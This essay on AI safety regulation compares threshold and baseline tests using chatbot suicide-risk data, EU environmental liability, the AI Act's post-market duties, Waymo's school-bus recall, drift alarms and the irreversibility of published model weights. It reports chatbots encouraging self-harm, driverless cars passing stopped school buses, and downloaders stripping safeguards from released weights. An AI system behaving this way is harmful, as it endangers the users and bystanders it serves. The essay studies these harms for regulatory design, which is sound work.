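A threshold test would need the number of people the chatbot harmed. OpenAI reports how often its model responds badly, but mostly relative to earlier models. It estimates that an update cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. On a set of difficult test conversations, the share of satisfactory responses rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail them, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.35 million wouldn't give a valid estimate of real failures. A bad response also doesn't always lead to an injury. These results compare the new model with OpenAI's previous one, so they don't show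 whether users are safer than they were before chatbots.

A baseline test would most obviously compare users with the general population. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, 5.2% of US adults reported serious thoughts of suicide. Surveys usually ask about the past year, whereas OpenAI's 0.15% figure covers a week. The yearly share would still be 0.15% if the same users were in distress every week, but 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if they were different people each week. That range includes 5.2%, so users could be in more or less distress than other people. The two figures also measure different things, since planning is more serious than having thoughts, ChatGPT's users live all over the world, and many people in distress never mention it to a chatbot.

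OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can have a large effect when the signs are so rare. Suppose that 0.05% of users are at risk and that the detector finds 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags about 0.1% of the other users, it will flag about 0.15% of all users, most of whom will not be at risk.

Even a reliably higher rate among users would not prove harm, because people who are already struggling may turn to chatbots for help. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) found that 51.5% of the chatbot users it surveyed had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, but this figure reflects the researchers' decision to recruit users with mental health concerns. Choosing a baseline is also hard, because the alternative to a chatbot differs between users. About 15% of the participants had received no professional care in the past year and may have no other help, while someone with a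 therapist may have a better conversation with them instead.

Other surveys ask directly about the chatbot's behaviour. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* found that 14.7% of 3,466 US adolescents surveyed reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This is closer to what a threshold test needs, and a limit on such encouragement would surely be far below 14.7%. But the figure relies on teenagers' own accounts, and it doesn't show how many of them came to harm or how often friends and websites encourage self-harm.

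A comparison group would help most. Researchers could randomly give some people access to a chatbot, or a safer version of one, and follow everyone for a year. To detect a 10% rise in suicide deaths with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, they would need about 1,650 deaths in the comparison group. At 14.2 deaths per 100,000 people, each group would need almost 12 million people. If researchers measured serious suicidal thoughts instead, about 30,000 people in each group would be enough. A company with hundreds of millions of users could feasibly run a trial of that size, though it would need careful safeguards for participants. Suicidal thoughts also only partly predict suicide deaths.

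Public incident reports can't replace such a trial. Mengesha and colleagues searched a database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two reports for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but put the number of harmful conversations behind the 2025 reports at between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of those conversations must come from a few reports that each covered many users, including one based on OpenAI's own statement. The apparent jump from two to at least 10,000 therefore reflects what people published, and the real trend could be much flatter.

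### Rules that combine the tests

Regulators don't have to choose one test. They can require a system to pass both, let it pass either, or set a looser limit as a ceiling and use the comparison below it. If U is the ceiling, with U higher than T, the rules are:

- Both: R1 ≤ the lower of T and R0 + d
- Either: R1 ≤ the higher of T and R0 + d
- Ceiling: R1 ≤ the lower of U and R0 + d

The ceiling rule has the same form as the first rule, but its threshold, U, is a risk that people would not tolerate even as an improvement, whereas T is a risk they find acceptable. The table uses a margin of zero and a ceiling of 1 death per 100 million miles, about three times the EU's limit.

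| System | Before | Both | Either | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with 0.25 deaths per 100 million miles | 1.10 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Car with 0.55 | 1.10 | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Car with 2.00, in a country with very dangerous roads | 3.00 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Car with 1.30 | 1.10 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Companion chatbot with one death per ten million users | 0 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |

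A regulator that requires both tests will not accept a system that makes people less safe, or one that is still very dangerous but better than its predecessor. It will also refuse the car with 0.55 deaths, even though that car would save many lives. The UN's 2026 rules for automated driving require both tests, but they mostly avoid this problem because they put no number on "unreasonable" risk, so a regulator can still accept a car that drives as well as a careful human.

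If passing either test is enough, a regulator can't block an improvement or ban a product over a tiny new risk. But the developer can choose whichever test is easier. European rail regulation offers a similar choice, which is less worrying there because the reference system must itself be safe enough to be approved today. Unless the regulator added a similar requirement, a frontier AI developer could compare its system with an unsafe one. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 could then have been enough to keep Fable 5 on sale, however dangerous both models were.

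The ceiling allows the lifesaving car and still stops people from using a terrible baseline to justify almost anything. But on bad roads, it rejects the car with 2.00 deaths and leaves people with human drivers, who cause 3.00. A regulator could allow such a car temporarily and set a date by which it must get below the ceiling.

The ceiling rule also rules out the companion chatbot and anything else that adds any new risk. A floor at the British "broadly acceptable" level, a one-in-a-million risk of death a year, would allow the chatbot. The floor should come with a cap on total deaths, because otherwise it would permit the same 1,000 deaths among a billion users.

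Measurement errors also affect the two rules differently. Suppose a dangerous system has a 5% chance of passing each test by mistake, and the mistakes are independent. It gets through 0.25% of the time if it must pass both tests and almost 10% of the time if it may pass either. If a safe system has a 20% chance of wrongly failing each test, it is refused 36% of the time when it must pass both and 4% of the time when it may pass either. In practice the mistakes are correlated, because both tests use the same estimate of R1. If a developer's evaluation misses a dangerous ability, the model can look acceptable on both tests, so a second test adds much less protection than these figures suggest.

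Any of these rules also needs a default for when evidence is missing. Nobody yet knows whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause, so a rule that requires proof before release would have kept them all off the market, while one that requires proof of harm before removal lets them stay. A regulator could instead allow the product for a limited time on condition that the company runs a proper comparison, and withdraw permission if it doesn't.

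## What follows when a deployed system fails

Withdrawing permission stops a system from doing more harm, but people may still be worse off than they were before it was deployed. How much the developer then has to put right depends on the test. A threshold test requires it to bring the risk down to the limit or below (R1 ≤ T), while the strict baseline test requires it to restore the earlier state (R1 ≤ R0). European environmental law has applied both rules side by side since 2007, so there is some evidence of what each costs.

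### Rivers and factory sites

The EU's Environmental Liability Directive, *Directive 2004/35/EC* (2004), requires companies to repair serious damage they cause to nature. They must restore damaged waters, protected species and habitats to their "baseline condition", but contaminated land only has to stop posing a significant risk to human health, given its current or approved future use. A company that poisons a river therefore has to restore its plants and fish, while one that contaminates a factory yard may be able to seal the contamination under concrete.

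The baseline is the condition that would have existed without the damage, which may differ from the condition in some earlier year. If a drought had already killed half the fish in a river, the polluter is liable only for the other half. Comparing today's world with what it would be without the AI system uses the same kind of baseline. Both comparisons have the same weakness, because someone has to estimate a condition that nobody can observe.

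If the damaged site can't fully recover, the company must provide something equivalent, at another site if necessary. It must also make up for what is lost during the recovery. Suppose a spill cuts a wetland's population of a protected bird from 100 breeding pairs to 40, and the population then rises steadily back to 100 pairs over six years. The average shortfall is 30 pairs, so the loss is 30 × 6 = 180 pair-years. The company could make up for this with new habitat that supports 12 extra pairs for 15 years, plus some extra to compensate for the delay.

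The two standards have different histories. When the European Commission planned the law, most countries already had rules for cleaning up contaminated land, but hardly any made polluters restore wildlife. For land, the Commission's *White Paper on environmental liability* (2000) proposed removing any serious threat and making the soil fit for its actual and plausible future use. Cost probably mattered too. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2002)17* (2002) counted about 300,000 sites that were definitely or potentially contaminated, and put the cost of a partial clean-up at €55–106 billion. The directive does not cover such old pollution, but the figures show how expensive a duty to restore all land could be.

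Even for wildlife, the Commission thought that exact replication would mostly be impossible or extremely expensive, so it aimed for a comparable condition. The directive also lets an authority switch from the baseline rule to a threshold rule. It may end the work once no significant risk remains to health, water or protected nature, if reaching the baseline would cost far more than the benefit justifies.

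The weaker rule for land bases its limit on human health, so it does not protect places without people. Its critics include the European Commission, whose *Evaluation of Directive 2004/35/EC* (2026) calls the rule inappropriate because it leaves out many forests and wetlands that few people visit.

### What restoration has cost

Up to 2013, twelve countries reported the costs of 142 cases under the directive. The average was €1.26 million, but five disasters accounted for 97% of the total. The other 137 cases cost an average of €41,490.

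Full restoration can cost far more than an ordinary clean-up. The European Commission's evaluation cites French government estimates that put the cost of a fire that released pesticides at just over €10,000 under other national law and €4 million under the directive. After a farmer in Belgium polluted a river with herbicide, removing soil and filtering the water cost an estimated €500,000. Breeding mussels and returning them to the river over eight to ten years added about €200,000.

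In the vast majority of water and wildlife cases for which the Commission has evidence, companies repaired only the damaged site and did not make up for what remained lost. Many cases never come under the directive. Danish municipalities screened 1,187 incidents between 2008 and 2011 to see whether it applied, and Denmark has reported one case since 2008. Companies have argued in court that the directive does not cover them, because other laws cost them less. A strict duty to restore can therefore protect less than it seems to, because it gives companies more reason to fight it.

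The duty also fails when the responsible party cannot pay. The Finnish state spent an estimated €100 million to protect lakes near a nickel and zinc mine whose operator had become insolvent. Some damage cannot be repaired at any price. In Italy, industrial solvents spread through 42 million cubic metres of groundwater. The authorities judged it impossible to clean the deepest layer, so they required work on other polluted water in the region instead.

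### Duties after an AI system's release

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start with monitoring and can end with the system's removal, but the Act contains no duty to restore.

1. **Monitoring.** The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements.
2. **Reporting.** The provider must report serious incidents to national authorities, including malfunctions that lead "directly or indirectly" to serious harm, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out. The deadline is between two and 15 days, depending on severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker.
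3. **Correction.** A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it.
4. **Removal.** An authority can order the same steps, normally within 15 working days. Withdrawal stops further supply. A recall also reaches systems already in use, which the provider must take back, take out of service or disable.

An authority can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk, and the provider then has to remove that risk. In each case the system must become acceptable or be withdrawn, but the provider doesn't have to return users to the position they were in before it was deployed.

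For general-purpose models with systemic risk, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a similar timetable: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the problem is resolved. These deadlines suit sudden accidents better than slow harm, such as a hiring system gradually becoming worse at judging older applicants, which can't be dated to a single day.

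For some time, no one will be able to judge how well the sequence works, because the main rules for high-risk systems have been postponed. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* also links a grace period to monitoring and incident reporting.

Victims have to seek compensation elsewhere. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. When a court awards damages, it applies a baseline rule by trying to put the victim where she would have been without the defect, but it does so with money.

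### Waymo's school-bus recall

US vehicle law also aims for an acceptable product. A manufacturer must recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, and repair them, replace them or refund the owner. Waymo's December 2025 recall applied this process to the software in more than 3,000 driverless cars.

The defect came from a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from holding up buses. A car would stop for a school bus with flashing lights, then drive on when its software determined that it might be blocking the bus, even though children could still be crossing. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the company received 12 citations in less than two months but knew of no collisions. The recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 onwards, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. But *Schools Flag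 Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools have counted violations since May 2025, so the problem may be older.

The remedy was another update, which Waymo finished installing on 17 November, before it announced the recall, but violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator. New driving software could not have corrected the assistant's answer without overriding it, so the system that needed repair included the people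 who advise the cars.

The Waymo car was one of six vehicles that passed the bus that morning, and the other five presumably had human drivers. The car was therefore not unusually dangerous compared with the traffic around it, but that is a weak defense for Waymo because the law forbids all drivers to pass.

NHTSA's inquiry into the update covers 2,895 vehicles. If Waymo is right that it has had no citations since March, the cars are probably now much closer to an acceptable standard. Citations are an imperfect measure, though, because somebody has to record and report each violation.

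A recall does not require a company to stop operating if it can repair the defect. Waymo's recall therefore did not restore the earlier state, in which there were no driverless cars to pass school buses. School districts in Austin and Atlanta urged Waymo to stop offering rides while children travel to and from school, which would have come closer to that state, and Austin was still asking for this in late January.

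Waymo defended itself over a different incident by comparing its car with a human driver. On 23 January the car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14, according to its model. Even if the car reacted better than a person would have, it could still have been going too fast for a street near a school. NHTSA is also investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time.

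### Drift from a system's own baseline

Engineers also use "baseline" for a system's own measured performance before release, as opposed to how safe people were without the system. This baseline is useful because performance can drift after release, even if nobody changes the software. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an AI system that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, so the relationship between fever and sepsis no longer matched the training data.

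A simple alarm rule can detect such a change. Suppose a system for sorting emergency patients missed 5% of serious cases in tests before release. Each month the hospital reviews 400 serious cases and counts how many the system missed.

1. At the old rate, the expected count is 400 × 0.05 = 20.
2. The standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation, is √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 4.36.
3. The alarm goes off if the count is more than three standard deviations above 20, which is 33.1. In practice that means 34 or more.

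If nothing has changed, the rule gives a false alarm about once in 40 years. Suppose also that staff without the system overlooked 8% of serious cases and that the hospital's limit is 10%. The alarm and the two tests then react at different points:

| True rate of overlooked cases | Chance of an alarm in a given month | Strict baseline test against staff | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | Pass | Pass |
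| 7% | 14% | Pass | Pass |
| 9% | 66% | Fail | Pass |
| 11% | 96% | Fail | Fail |

At 7%, the system is much worse than it was at release but still better than the staff and well under the limit. Developers often release systems that perform better than the limit requires, so a system can get worse without crossing it. An alarm should therefore trigger an investigation, not an automatic shutdown. The hospital may still want to act at 7%, since 5% is achievable and the rate may keep rising.

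The rule is slow to catch small changes. At 7%, the hospital would wait about seven months on average for an alarm. It could detect the drift sooner by adding up each month's excess. The hospital also needs to know which cases were serious, and it may learn that only when a patient it sent home comes back.

An alarm based on the rate also stays silent if the total harm rises only because the hospital treats more patients.

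### Planned changes to medical AI

Developers can correct drift by retraining a system, but the retrained version is no longer quite the one that regulators reviewed. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022 the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". FDA guidance gives the plan three parts:

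- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, with pass marks set beforehand
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

A plan might let a company retrain its software on images from a new scanner if the software still detects at least 90% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans. If the retrained version detects 88%, the company cannot install it under the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

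A pass mark tied to the original version, or a fixed minimum such as 90%, prevents the gradual decline that can occur when each device is compared only with the one before it. Congress also limited drift between products by requiring a company that seeks clearance by comparison with an older device to use the version the FDA reviewed, not one its maker later changed under a plan.

### What withdrawal cannot undo

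A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights have been published, because anyone may have kept a copy. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but those requests could not remove copies on private computers. A recall order for such a model could do little more than stop the developer from distributing it.

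People also adapt to a system while it is in use. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users who had become attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Taking a chatbot away from someone who relies on it for company does not restore her earlier life, because she may have let friendships lapse. Withdrawing it abruptly could harm her even if the chatbot was bad for her.

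Skills can also fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without AI found at least one such growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. But if the doctors did lose skill, switching off the AI would leave patients worse off than before the centres adopted it.

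Let R2 be the risk after withdrawal. The strict baseline test assumes that R2 = R0, but lost skills or staff can raise R2. In the hospital example, suppose the system has drifted and now overlooks 11%, which is above the limit, and that staff who once overlooked 8% would now overlook 13% without it. Switching it off would immediately make patients less safe. The hospital would have to retrain its staff first, or supervise the failing system more closely while it did so.

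The easiest remedy is to keep staff from losing the ability to work without the system. A hospital could have its staff handle a tenth of cases without it, which would keep them in practice and show how well they do today without AI, a baseline that otherwise becomes impossible to observe. But if the system is better than the staff, those patients get worse care.

### Whether irreversible releases need a stricter test

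The harm from a mistaken release continues after someone notices it unless the developer can reverse the release. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $10 million a year for ten years, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous and also causes $80 million of damage a year, for a net annual loss of $70 million. Either a year of use or a year of testing before release would reveal the danger. The table shows the expected net benefit in millions of dollars.

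| | Release now | Test for a year first |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the company's servers, which it can switch off | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 70 = 83 | 0.9 × 90 = 81 |
| Published weights | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 700 = 20 | 0.9 × 90 = 81 |

The risk in the first year is the same in both rows, but the better decision differs. Releasing at once is worthwhile if the chance of danger is below 12.5% for the hosted model or below 1.4% for published weights. A single yearly limit for both kinds of release would ignore this difference, so irreversibility justifies a stricter limit.

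Irreversibility is a weaker argument for the strict baseline test, which would forbid any added risk. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, since patients may die while waiting for a diagnostic tool. The permanence of published weights has benefits too, because researchers can keep studying the same model for years and no company can take it away from them. Withdrawing a hosted model also doesn't fully reverse its release, because attackers keep whatever they have already learned from it.

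The example also relies on the optimistic assumption that testing reveals as much as use does. A developer can reduce this problem by offering a model on its own servers first and publishing the weights only after a period without serious incidents. Such a period is imperfect evidence, because people who download the model can remove safeguards that worked on the server, but it lets the developer learn about some problems while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

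Regulators could also require developers to hold insurance or set money aside before an irreversible release. The environmental directive only encourages this, and Finnish taxpayers paid as a result. Either measure would help compensate victims and give the developer a reason to be careful. But the developer still could not recall the weights, so these measures can supplement a stricter limit but not replace it.
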